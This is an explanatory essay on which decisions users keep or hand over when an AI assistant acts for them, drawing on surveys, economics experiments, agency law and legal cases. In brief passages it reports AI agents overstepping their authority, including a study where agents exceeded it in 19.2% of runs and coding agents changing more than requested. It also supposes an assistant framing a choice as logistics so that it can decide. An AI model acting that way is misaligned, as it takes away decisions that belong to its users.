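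| "I'll check with my sister" | Reserved, perhaps jointly with the sister | Strong | The user later writes "go ahead" |
| Silence in the first message | Slightly towards delegated, for routine details | Weak | The user plans to decide later, or never noticed the choice |
| Silence after the assistant has raised the choice and its deadline | Towards delegated | Moderate | The user has not read the message |

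## Which choices do people want to keep, and how much is keeping them worth?

Many requests contain no wording that shows whether the user means to keep a choice or hand it over. An assistant arranging the birthday dinner then has to go by the kind of choice and what it knows about the user. It might assume, for example, that people want to make decisions about family themselves but will let an assistant pick the table. Some researchers have tested such assumptions by asking people what they would hand over to an AI. Others have measured how much money people give up to keep a decision.

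### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one randomly chosen scenario per area. The tasks ranged from finding recipes and booking travel to getting support in emotional distress. Respondents imagined an AI that could do the whole task and rated how much of the task they would want the AI to do, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

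| Area of life | Average amount respondents would hand over (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

People disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. Even for travel, 21% of answers left everything to the AI and 10% left it nothing. Personal finance averages near the middle of the scale, but 17% of answers were at one end and nearly 19% at the other.

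People can hand over the work of a task and still keep its decisions. The high average for travel is therefore better evidence that they want help with booking than that they want someone else to pick the hotel.

Wheeler and colleagues then looked at which other answers went with wanting more automation, holding constant the area, the scenario and the respondent's background. Trust in the AI was most strongly linked, with each extra point on a five-point trust scale going with 0.47 of a point more automation. Wanting the AI to lead when it works in a team with a person came next, at 0.20, although that is nearly the same preference as wanting more automation. People also wanted to hand over more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who feared that automation would make their life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to hand over slightly less, with a difference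 of about a third of a point between no worry and extreme worry.

Respondents also rated how much the task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither rating predicted how willing they were to hand the task over, once the analysis accounted for trust and the other factors. But the analysis also held the scenario constant, so it mostly compared people judging the same task. It could still be that nearly everyone keeps the tasks that matter most to identity. Average willingness to hand over mental health and emotional support was low, which fits that idea, but respondents also trusted AI least in that area, which might explain the result just as well.

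### How many people mention the last word

Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task also described, in their own words, how it should do it. Of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, 8.8% (about 190) explicitly kept the right to review, approve or make the final decision. One person wanted the AI to find and coordinate times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep authority over the important decisions, but 8.8% is rather thin support for "often".

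Assuming that the other 91% were happy for the AI to decide would be a bigger mistake. Two thirds of the answers (66.2%) asked the AI to help, suggest, explain or work alongside the person, and 48.0% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result. Since 25.6% did both, about 41% asked for help of this kind without asking the AI to carry anything out, and only about 22% did the reverse. Someone who wants help comparing restaurants will presumably choose the restaurant themselves, and has no reason to say so.

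The question also asked people to describe how the AI should work, so they may not have thought to mention who decides. It left out the 16% of cases where the respondent wanted the AI to do nothing, even though people kept the most for themselves in those cases. When respondents rated how far an AI should take the lead in a team with a person, the average was 2.65 out of 5, so many evidently wanted more say than they wrote down.

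The 8.8% is therefore best understood as the share who mention final authority without prompting. The share who want it is probably larger, but the survey doesn't measure by how much. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people a direct question about who should make each decision, then compare the answers with what they wrote unprompted.

### The task or the person

An assistant that uses the type of task to decide which choices to make itself assumes that people largely agree about which tasks to hand over. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tested this assumption with 203 software developers who use AI coding agents, programs that write code and run commands for them. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

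Average ratings differed by activity. Agents received a rating of 4 or 5 from 53% of developers for testing and 51% for documentation, compared with 34% for planning and 39% for security and compliance. But some developers supervised even testing closely, and some let agents plan independently. In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities accounted for 2.1%.

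If an assistant had to guess a developer's rating, knowing the activity would reduce its typical error by about 1% compared with always guessing the overall average. Knowing how much autonomy that developer generally gives would reduce it by about 15%.

The developer's general level and the activity's average leave 70.3% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is probably measurement error, and some may come from how particular developers feel about particular activities. For example, a developer who likes designing systems may keep the planning but gladly hand over the tests, while a colleague does the reverse. Because each developer rated each activity only once, the model can't separate these two sources. If individual patterns like these matter a lot, what someone is doing could be quite informative, but only to an assistant that knows that person's pattern.

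Software development is a single line of work, so activities within it might differ less than activities across a whole life. However, the results from Wheeler and colleagues point the same way. Their averages and the overall spread of their answers imply that the nine areas of life accounted for only about 4% of the variation in what respondents would hand over, even though those areas were as different as travel and emotional distress. (Individual tasks within an area may differ more than the areas do.)

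The fact that a request is about travel is therefore weak evidence of who should choose the hotel. What happens during the task may be better evidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Similar situations can come up in any activity. For the dinner, they might include paying the deposit or adding a guest nobody mentioned.

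### Putting a price on a decision

None of these surveys shows why people keep decisions. A user may want to choose the restaurant because they expect to choose better than the assistant would, and a good enough assistant would remove that reason. But they may want to choose even if the assistant would do equally well. In that case, economists say the right to decide has *intrinsic value*, meaning value beyond any better result it brings.

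People who keep a decision usually also affect the result, so it is hard to measure how much they value the decision itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a two-part experiment to separate the two. They paired volunteers in Zurich as a "principal" and an "agent", one of whom would run a project. Whoever ran it chose between two versions of the project and also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which cost them points but set the percentage chance of success. In one of the ten games, the principal earned 220 points if the project succeeded under the version that suited the principal, 190 if it succeeded under the version that suited the agent, and 100 if it failed under either version.

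The principal started with the right to run the project and could pass it to the agent. The researchers asked principals to name the lowest effort at which they would let the agent take over, because a simple choice between keeping and delegating would have depended on how hard they expected the agent to work. The agent chose an effort without knowing this minimum and ran the project only if that effort reached it. A principal's best answer was the exact effort at which they did not mind who ran the project, whatever they expected the agent to do. With a higher minimum, they could end up keeping a project they would rather have passed on, and with a lower one, they could lose a project they would rather have kept.

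At that point the principal has judged two gambles equally good. Suppose a principal who keeps the project would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. The principal then gets 184 points with a 60% chance and 64 with a 40% chance, or 136 on average. If the agent runs the project with an effort of 40, the principal gets 190 points with a 40% chance and 100 with a 60% chance, which is also 136 on average. A principal who cared only about average earnings would therefore set the minimum at 40.

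Now suppose the principal also insists on a minimum effort of 60 from the agent. Delegating at that level would pay the principal 154 points on average. By setting the minimum there, the principal indicates that delegating for 154 points is no better than keeping the project and earning 136, so they would give up 18 points to make the decision themselves.

Real principals also care about risk, and perhaps about what their partner earns, so comparing averages isn't enough. To account for this, Bartling and colleagues used the second part of the experiment to turn each principal's choices into 20 lotteries, two from each game, with the same payments and probabilities. They presented the lotteries in random order, without mentioning projects or delegation or saying where the lotteries came from. For each lottery, principals stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead.

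In the first part, the principals had treated the two lotteries from each game as equally good when one of them came with the right to decide. Without that right, they valued the lotteries based on delegation 16.7% more highly on average. They should have valued both equally if the right had no value of its own, so in the first part they had wanted a better lottery in return for giving up the decision.

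The difference appeared in all ten games, and 83% of the 69 principals showed it on average. It doesn't seem to come from a belief that taking part improves the outcome, because 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. Principals who were more averse to losses did not place a higher value on deciding. When the researchers doubled all the payments, the value of deciding roughly doubled too.

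Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found a similar preference with a simpler design. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their stated beliefs about the chances, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%, and on average were willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Overconfidence about their answers can't explain the difference, because the 56.4% figure is based on participants' own beliefs.

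These experiments don't show why people value deciding. They might dislike being subject to another person's decision, enjoy having power over someone else, or want to carry out a decision of their own. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment by Bartling and colleagues in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. Some principals faced a human agent, and others faced a computer program with no other person involved. A third group faced a program that decided on behalf of a passive human, so principals could still affect another person but no other person could decide for them.

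If people mainly wanted power or independence, they should have valued deciding less when no other person was involved. The value didn't fall significantly in either country. With only the program involved, principals still valued the delegation lotteries about 37 points more in France and 41 points more in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues call the remaining motive *self-reliance*, the desire to implement one's own decision. The term is partly a label for whatever other people's involvement doesn't explain, although further tests gave no sign that principals were just avoiding the program's randomness. Another experiment they discuss did find that people valued independence, so the motive remains unsettled.

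This result shows that people can want to keep a decision even when no other person would take it, so a user might want to choose the restaurant however obedient and modest the assistant is. But the experiments don't provide a percentage that an assistant could apply to dinners, because the participants were mostly students, the decisions were about money, and each one was already in front of them. A user who has to read twelve menus before choosing may find that keeping the decision isn't worth the time.

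### When an AI offers to take over

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An *advisor* recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. A *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move for the player, who could not veto it. The same language model powered all three, and players could always ignore the help and make their own moves.

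When players were asked which they would want if they played again, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI at all. But groups did best with access to the delegate. Human groups in an earlier study had achieved about 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, while the advisor and the coach added little. The improvement with the delegate was statistically significant when tested alone (p = .033) but not after correcting for the three comparisons (p = .10), so the evidence is only suggestive.

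Players may have preferred the advisor because they doubted the AI. This is a simpler explanation than another case of people paying to keep control, though some players did talk about it that way. One said of the advisor, "I also like that I still have full control." Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players that the AI outperformed humans in simulations. A player who suspects that an AI bargains badly has a good reason to check its moves, even if they put no value on deciding for its own sake. Players who trusted AI more before the games also used it more, and one who wanted no help explained, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own."

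The players also had little chance to learn otherwise. Access to the delegate brought an individual only a small gain, which was not statistically significant, so those who preferred the advisor gave up little they could have noticed. Zhu and colleagues favour *algorithm aversion* as the explanation, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that eases when people can modify the output. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate this from ordinary doubt about the delegate's competence. The experiments by Bartling, Owens and Ferreira and their colleagues can rule out that doubt as an explanation, because their methods account for what participants expected from the other side.

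Both reasons probably operate. If users keep a choice because they doubt the assistant, they should hand over more as it shows it can choose well, which would fit the strong link with trust that Wheeler and colleagues found. If they keep it because they want to decide, a better assistant won't change their minds. The same user could keep the choice of wine because they doubt the assistant's taste, and the choice of restaurant because they want to make it themselves. If the assistant then picked several good wines, that would be a reason to expect the user to let it choose the wine, but not the restaurant.

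An assistant that shares the user's values may also not be enough. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people in the US and the UK about their values, then showed each person three AI advisors discussing everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. One advisor matched both the decision the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, while the others matched only the decision or only the reasons.

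Participants then considered new tasks and said which of the advisors they would consult, let draft a message or let act on their behalf. They refused all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting, even though an advisor built to match their values was always available. In the other 62% of choices about acting, they were willing to let one of the advisors go ahead.

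People who keep the right to decide do not always use it much. In the bargaining games, players who asked the advisor for a proposal submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. They may still have wanted to keep the approval step. A user can want to be asked about the restaurant and then say yes to the first suggestion, so an assistant can't conclude from a string of quick approvals that the user no longer wants to be asked.

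### Choices people would rather not make

The evidence so far suggests that most people like to decide, at least a little. People are also glad to give up some choices. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams report eight experiments on when people let someone else choose. People delegated more when a choice was difficult, whether or not the decision was important and whether or not the other person had any expertise.

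They support the explanation that people want to avoid blame for choosing badly. A diner can be disappointed by a bad meal no matter who chose it, but regrets it only if they feel responsible for the choice. Steffel and Williams found that anticipating either feeling played a part, but only anticipated regret directly led people to delegate.

Participants in a pilot study ranked 14 flavours of ice cream, then imagined that only their fourth and fifth choices were available and that they disliked the one they got. They rated their own responsibility at an average of 5.91 out of 7 if they had picked the flavour themselves, and 4.52 if they had asked the server to pick. Their rating of the server's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27. Delegating shifted some of the blame, although participants still held themselves more responsible than the server.

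Users may find it harder to shift blame to an assistant than to a waiter. A user whose guests dislike the restaurant can say the assistant chose it, but the guests may reply that the user should have checked. The experiments involved human helpers, so they don't show whether handing a hard choice to software brings the same relief.

These findings are consistent with the experiments on the value of deciding, because the choices were different. Principals in Zurich chose between gambles with known payments. Steffel and Williams studied people who found it hard to choose between their options, where thinking longer might not help. Dhar had earlier found that people in the same kind of situation, with closely matched options, postpone the choice. A user stuck between two restaurants may therefore put off the choice or welcome an offer to make it for them. Their hesitation shows that they find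 the choice hard, but not whether they would rather postpone it or hand it over.

People are also more willing to give up an unappealing choice when they are making it for someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Steffel, Williams and a colleague on business decisions, hotels and meals. People were two or three times as likely to delegate such a choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves. The birthday dinner has several choices like that. If thirteen people want to come and there are twelve places, the user may be glad to let someone else decide who is left out.

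The most extreme choices are those where every option is terrible. For *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed parents who had faced the decision to withdraw life support from their infant. In some cases the parents had decided, and in others the doctors had. The researchers also ran three laboratory studies with similar hypothetical decisions. People who saw themselves as the cause of the decision felt worse than people for whom someone else had decided.

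According to a summary by Medical Xpress (2009), those who chose felt worse but were more confident that the decision was the best one. Both groups disliked making the choice alone, and they also disliked having the doctors make it for them. It helped when doctors described withdrawing treatment as "the only thing to do", because people could then distance themselves from the choice.

Whether to invite the uncle is a far smaller matter, but a user could have the same mixed feelings about it. They may dread deciding and still resent finding that the assistant has decided. Distress about a choice is therefore poor evidence of delegation. The user may want company in the decision, for example help in thinking through how the mother would react, without wanting anyone else to make it. (What patients want from their doctors is a larger subject, and medicine has its own ways of dividing decisions.)

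### Which features of a choice are useful cues

High stakes don't show that a user wants to be the one who decides. Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued deciding more when the payments were larger, but only roughly in proportion to the payments. Steffel and Williams found that people handed over hard choices whether or not the choices mattered. High stakes do make a wrong guess more harmful, and the developers' wish for check-ins before critical changes suggests that users expect to hear about such choices.

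*Reversibility* has some support, mostly from what people say. In more than half of their answers about what would lead them to grant more autonomy, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Similarly, the survey respondent who wanted to approve appointments wanted to do so before they were confirmed, after which changing one's mind becomes harder. But none of the experiments varied how easily people could undo a decision. Users may care just as much about choosing a restaurant when the booking is free to cancel, and merely find it easier to forgive an assistant that chose for them.

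There is less evidence than one might expect that people want to keep choices because they involve *identity and relationships*. People are least willing to hand over tasks involving mental health and emotional support, but low trust in AI may be the reason. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, neither a task's bearing on identity nor its effect on loved ones made an independent difference. Ferreira and colleagues found no significant desire for power over others, and the studies of passing the buck show that people can be especially keen to hand off a choice that affects others. So when a choice involves family, there is good reason to suspect that the user has feelings about it, but they could want either to keep it or to hand it over. Nobody in these studies was deciding whether to invite an estranged relative, so it would be rash to infer from them that a user would be content to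 let an assistant decide that.

*Enjoyment* of choosing is a better-supported sign that a user means to keep a choice, although its effect is modest. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, fear of losing fulfilment was the only concern independently associated with delegating less. Among the developers, 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A user who describes the restaurants they have been reading about, or asks how one wine differs from another, is showing some interest in choosing, and an assistant that chose for them would be doing something they wanted to do themselves.

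When the user has to decide soon and fears getting it wrong, the difficulty of a choice is a cue that they want to delegate it. The cue is less reliable when they can wait, since they may prefer to postpone the decision.

These features are all averages over people who differ a great deal. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, 16% of principals put a negative value on deciding and would have accepted a slightly worse gamble to avoid it. The standard deviation across principals was 15.6 percentage points, almost as large as the average value of 16.7%. Someone who valued deciding in one game tended to value it in others, though only with moderate consistency, and Ferreira and colleagues found much the same in France and Japan.

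It is also hard to tell from someone's general profile what they want to keep. After Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust and the other features of the task, a respondent's general attitude to AI and how often they used it made no significant difference, but having used AI for that particular task before did. This is a reason to look at what a user has done with similar choices rather than sort users into types. The developers' ratings imply that the autonomy a developer gives in one activity correlates only at about 0.28 with what the same developer gives in another, which suggests that past choices are a weaker guide to choices of a different kind. If a user let the assistant choose the wine last Christmas, the assistant has fair reason to expect the same in June, but much less reason to expect the user to let it choose the seating plan.

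## How do law and the professions divide decisions between helper and client?

A user's past behavior and the kind of choice involved give an assistant only a rough idea of whether the user wants to decide. Brokers, lawyers and surgeons face the same uncertainty about their clients, and courts have long had to rule on who was entitled to decide, usually after a helper made a choice that the client considers their own. Under agency law, the general law of acting for someone else, the answer depends on what the helper could reasonably believe. Lawyers' professional rules list certain decisions that always belong to the client, and surgeons need consent to each operation.

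### What an agent may reasonably believe

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, such as a company's buyer or a nephew who sells his aunt's car for her. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American case law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines *actual authority*. The agent must reasonably believe, when acting, that the principal wishes the agent to act in that way, and this belief must fit what the principal has said and done (the principal's "manifestations").

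Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct call for or imply, and also whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If the agent knows that the principal gives a word an unusual meaning, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent has to interpret the principal's words and conduct as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context. An assistant that knows its user calls a restaurant "nice" only if it is quiet should therefore look for a quiet one.

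Lawyers say an agent has *express* authority to do what the principal directly asked for, and *implied* authority to do what is incidental to it. An agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, and an auctioneer may accept bids. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, treat implied authority as how the law handles what computer scientists call underspecification. For example, if a principal asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier, the agent may pick one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m., and the post has been unreliable, the agent may reasonably pay UPS $95 even though the post office charges $75. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

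Implied authority covers many of the small choices in the birthday dinner. An assistant authorized to book a restaurant may also give the user's name, accept the restaurant's ordinary cancellation terms and take whatever shape of table is available.

Its limits depend on how closely an act relates to the job. In another example from Open Casebook, an agent has authority to buy some rare gaming books for Paul. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause to the contract requiring Paul to take any claims about the bullying to arbitration instead of court. The agent has no authority to sign that contract, because nobody would take a wish to buy books to include giving up an unrelated right to a trial. A California court reasoned similarly in 2018 about a tax and estate-planning lawyer who had signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

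An agent can bind a principal to terms the principal has never seen. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The homeowners were probably surprised, but the court held them to those terms, including an arbitration clause, because people who hire a roofer expect the roofer to buy and open shingles as part of the job.

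Under the Restatement, an agent's authority also ends, even if the principal says nothing, once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the mother goes into hospital the week before her birthday, an assistant that has read about it can't justify paying the deposit by pointing to the original request. A price change can matter too. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, and note that an agent sent out for groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu has to weigh the higher price against going without a staple.

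This test differs from whether a choice is delegated or reserved, which depends on what the user actually intends. If a user regards finding the restaurant as part of the present, but the assistant has no way of knowing this, the assistant may well act within its authority when it books a table. It still takes the choice away from the user. Agency law is mainly about who is responsible for an act and whom it binds, so a blameless mistake of this kind can go unnoticed.

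An agent who exceeds the authority given breaches a duty to the principal, even if the principal benefits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents, which overstepped in 19.2% of its test runs.

### Approval afterwards

A principal can adopt something an agent did without authority. Lawyers call this *ratification*, and it binds the principal as if the agent had had authority all along. Users do something similar when they approve a restaurant booking that an assistant made without asking.

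Ratification is legally valid only if the principal knows all the material facts and approves the particular act. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision". In *Ratification*, DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, illustrates how strictly courts can apply this rule. A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the $25,000 from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that keeping this money amounted to approving the settlement. The court refused to treat it as approval without looking further into the facts, since nothing the client had signed mentioned approving anything.

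Silence alone doesn't ratify an act, even if the principal knows everything about it, but it can if earlier dealings give the other side reason to take silence as a yes, or if the principal keeps the benefit. Countries differ over how to end the uncertainty. In Germany, the other party to the contract can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code, treated silence after such a demand as approval, and a later version reversed that rule. Legal drafters disagree about what silence means even after a direct question, so it is not surprising that assistants find it hard to interpret.

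These conditions show when a satisfied user has really approved of a choice. A user who enjoys the meal has kept the benefit of the choice, but may not know that the assistant chose between two restaurants, or why it picked this one.

A principal may also go along with an unauthorised act only because undoing it would be worse. In an illustration from the Restatement, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what they can, but this doesn't release the agent from liability. A user who keeps an unwanted restaurant booking because the deposit is non-refundable is in much the same position. An assistant would be wrong to record the dinner as evidence that the user likes having it choose restaurants.

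DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal decides after seeing how things turned out. A principal may approve a lucky purchase that no sensible agent would have made, and reject a careful one that lost money when the market fell. Approval is therefore poor evidence that the agent was right to go ahead without asking. DeMott adds that many agents who overstep are mistaken about their authority, so rejection is not much evidence of bad faith either.

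### The client's ends and the lawyer's means

Lawyers are agents too, but their professional rules set out in more detail who decides. The standard American text is Rule 1.2(a) of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) compares with each state's version. Under the rule, a lawyer must "abide by a client's decisions concerning the objectives of representation" and consult the client about the means. The lawyer may also do whatever the client has impliedly authorised. The client decides whether to settle a case and, in a criminal case, what to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

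The official comment that the D.C. Bar publishes with its version of the rule states that "a clear distinction between objectives and means sometimes cannot be drawn". Under the comment, the lawyer handles technical and tactical questions but should defer to the client about expense and harm to third persons, although both are normally questions of means. For example, a harsh cross-examination of the client's brother might help win a case about their parents' house, but the client will have to deal with him after the case.

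The birthday dinner has the same difficulty. The dinner seems to be the objective and the restaurant a means, but choosing the restaurant is also an objective for a user who sees finding it as part of the present. The two exceptions in the comment are easier to apply. The deposit is an expense, and inviting the uncle affects him and the mother, so a lawyer following the comment would leave both decisions to the user without having to classify them as ends or means.

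A lawyer's duty to consult the client is separate from the duty to obey. *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, a commentary on the rule, concludes that a lawyer may not act even on a question of means without first consulting the client. That can hardly apply to every small step, such as each objection in court, because the rule also allows impliedly authorised acts. But it does suggest that a client should hear about the general approach in time to comment on it.

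For criminal cases, the best-known list of decisions reserved for the client comes from *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). Barnes wanted his court-appointed lawyer to raise several arguments on appeal, and the lawyer left some out. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the accused has the final say over "certain fundamental decisions" but can't compel an appointed lawyer to press every respectable argument. *What Public Defenders Don't (Have to) Tell Their Clients* lists four such decisions: whether to plead guilty, whether to testify at trial, whether to have a jury and whether to appeal. Barnes could therefore decide whether to appeal, but his lawyer could choose the arguments. On the listed decisions, according to *§ 28.05 The Right of Self-Representation*, the lawyer must consult the defendant and obtain consent, so a defendant's failure to object doesn't count as a guilty plea.

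Each decision on the list can give up a right that belongs to the defendant, who will also serve any sentence. Courts can therefore assign these decisions in advance, without knowing anything about the person or how much they care. A defendant with no opinion about juries is still asked about one, which takes little time in a case that may last for months. A decision's effect on the outcome doesn't determine whether it is on the list. The choice of arguments isn't listed, though it may matter more to an appeal than anything else.

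Lists also produce odd results in cases they don't name. In *People v. Hogan*, New York's highest court later held that the lawyer decides whether a defendant testifies before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges. The court treated this as a matter of strategy, although testifying at trial is one of the four decisions that belong to the defendant. New Hampshire dropped the named decisions from its version of Rule 1.2 because, as a note from the New Hampshire Judicial Branch explains, they are "by no means exclusive" and other decisions will bind the lawyer depending on the facts. A lawyer or an assistant with a short list of reserved choices may too easily conclude that the client has handed over all the others.

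### Two admissions of guilt

Neither the rule nor the list mentions a lawyer admitting a client's guilt to the jury without a guilty plea. In two murder cases where lawyers did this, much depended on the client's reaction.

In *Florida v. Nixon*, the evidence against Nixon was overwhelming. His lawyer, Michael Corin, had offered a guilty plea in return for a life sentence, but the prosecution wanted the death penalty. Corin decided to concede guilt at the trial and focus on persuading the jury to spare Nixon's life. According to the New York Times, he tried three times to discuss this strategy with Nixon, who neither agreed nor refused. The jury recommended the death penalty.

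Florida's supreme court considered the concession equivalent to a guilty plea, which would have required Nixon's express consent. The U.S. Supreme Court (2004) disagreed, because the prosecution still had to prove its case and Nixon could still appeal over trial errors. It found that Corin had met his duty to explain the strategy, and that Nixon's silence did not make it unreasonable to go ahead. The Court therefore sent the case back for Florida's judges to assess Corin's work by the ordinary test of whether it fell below a reasonable professional standard.

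In *McCoy v. Louisiana*, prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with killing three relatives of his estranged wife. McCoy insisted he had been in Houston at the time and was the victim of a conspiracy. His lawyer, Larry English, thought nobody would believe this and that admitting the killings was the only way to avoid a death sentence. McCoy told him not to admit them. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules lawyers cannot defy their clients' wishes*, English told the jury that McCoy was the killer but lacked the mental capacity for first-degree murder, while McCoy took the stand and repeated his alibi. The jury convicted him on all three counts and voted for the death penalty.

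The Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2018, holding that a defendant has the right to choose the objective of the defence. A defendant can therefore insist that a lawyer not admit guilt, even if the lawyer thinks, from experience, that admitting it would be better. The Court explained that someone might care more about never admitting to killing their own family than about avoiding execution, or might prefer even a small chance of acquittal to life in prison. McCoy's lawyer, English, could know a lot about juries without knowing which of these mattered most to McCoy.

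A defendant who complains about a lawyer's work normally must show that the work was unreasonably poor and that there is a reasonable chance the result would have been different without the mistake. McCoy would have had trouble showing either, because his lawyer, English, had a plausible strategy and a jury might well have convicted McCoy whatever English said. But Justia's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) reports that the Court set this test aside because the case concerned "the client's autonomy, not counsel's competence". The Court treated the violation as a *structural* error, which requires a new trial whether or not it changed the result.

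As a summary on publicdefenders.us explains, an error can be structural when the right protects something other than the defendant's interest in not being wrongly convicted. The right to decide whether to admit guilt protects a person's say over their own defence. McCoy lost that say as soon as the trial judge allowed English to take over the decision, and an accurate verdict could not restore it, so whether the jury would have convicted him anyway was irrelevant. The Court also reasoned that nobody can work out what a jury would have done otherwise, because hearing a defendant's own lawyer admit the killings will almost certainly sway it.

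Justice Alito and two colleagues dissented, arguing that English had not conceded guilt, because he admitted that McCoy did the shootings but denied the intent that first-degree murder requires. Lawyers routinely decide which elements of a crime to dispute. Whether the decision was McCoy's therefore depended partly on how it was described. Choosing which elements to contest sounds like tactics, while choosing whether to say McCoy did it sounds like the point of having a defence. An assistant can likewise describe a choice in a way that suits it. For example, it could describe giving the uncle the twelfth place at a table as filling a seat, which sounds like logistics.

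The two decisions are consistent, given what each client knew and said. Corin could proceed after he explained his plan and his client gave no answer, but English could not proceed after his client clearly refused. The Nixon ruling doesn't cover a lawyer who never raised the matter with the client, and Corin would have needed more than silence to enter an actual guilty plea.

### The wrong ear

Some years before these rules took shape, an operation in Minnesota led to one of the most cited cases on medical consent, *Mohr v. Williams*. By Brown's account in that case, Anna Mohr consulted an ear specialist in St. Paul about her right ear, and he found a perforated eardrum and a large polyp. He couldn't examine her left ear properly, and she agreed to an operation on the right one. Once she was under anaesthetic, he examined both ears again and found the right one less diseased than he had thought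 and the left one worse. He consulted her family doctor, who was in the room, and operated on the left ear.

The operation was skilful, although Mohr said it had damaged her hearing. She sued for battery, which in law means unauthorised touching, even without any wish to hurt. The jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial, and both sides appealed. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the order in 1905 but rejected the surgeon's argument that he had done nothing unlawful. Lewis (1906), writing on a later appeal in *Mohr v. Williams*, restates the main holding that operating on the left ear without express or implied consent was an assault and battery. The court left a jury to decide whether anything Mohr had said or done implied consent.

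Consent to surgery covers a particular procedure, not the patient's general aim. Under agency law, the surgeon could have made a good argument for his choice, since Mohr presumably wanted to hear better, her left ear needed treatment more, and he had the expertise to judge this. An agent sent to one shop for printer paper who buys the same paper at another has probably stayed within the job, but a surgeon who switches ears has exceeded the patient's consent. The stricter rule is justified because surgery affects a person's body, and because Mohr would soon wake up and could answer for herself.

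The quality of the operation still affected the amount of money at stake. The damages were to depend on the character and extent of the injury, and the 1905 court said that a jury should also consider the surgeon's good faith and any benefit from the operation. Mohr could therefore win her case and receive very little if the operation had helped her. McCoy's remedy did not vary in this way, since a new trial is the same whether the lawyer's decision was wise or foolish. (Philosophers disagree about why deciding for someone might wrong them when it does them no harm.)

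The court in *Mohr* also described when a surgeon may go ahead without asking. If an accident has left someone unconscious and they need prompt treatment, a doctor may do what is reasonably necessary to save life or limb, and the law treats the patient as having consented. A surgeon who discovers an unexpected condition during an authorised operation may also treat it if leaving it would endanger the patient's life or health. Neither rule covered Mohr's case, because the surgeon found the disease in a separate examination of an ear he had no permission to treat, and the evidence did not show that waiting would have caused serious harm.

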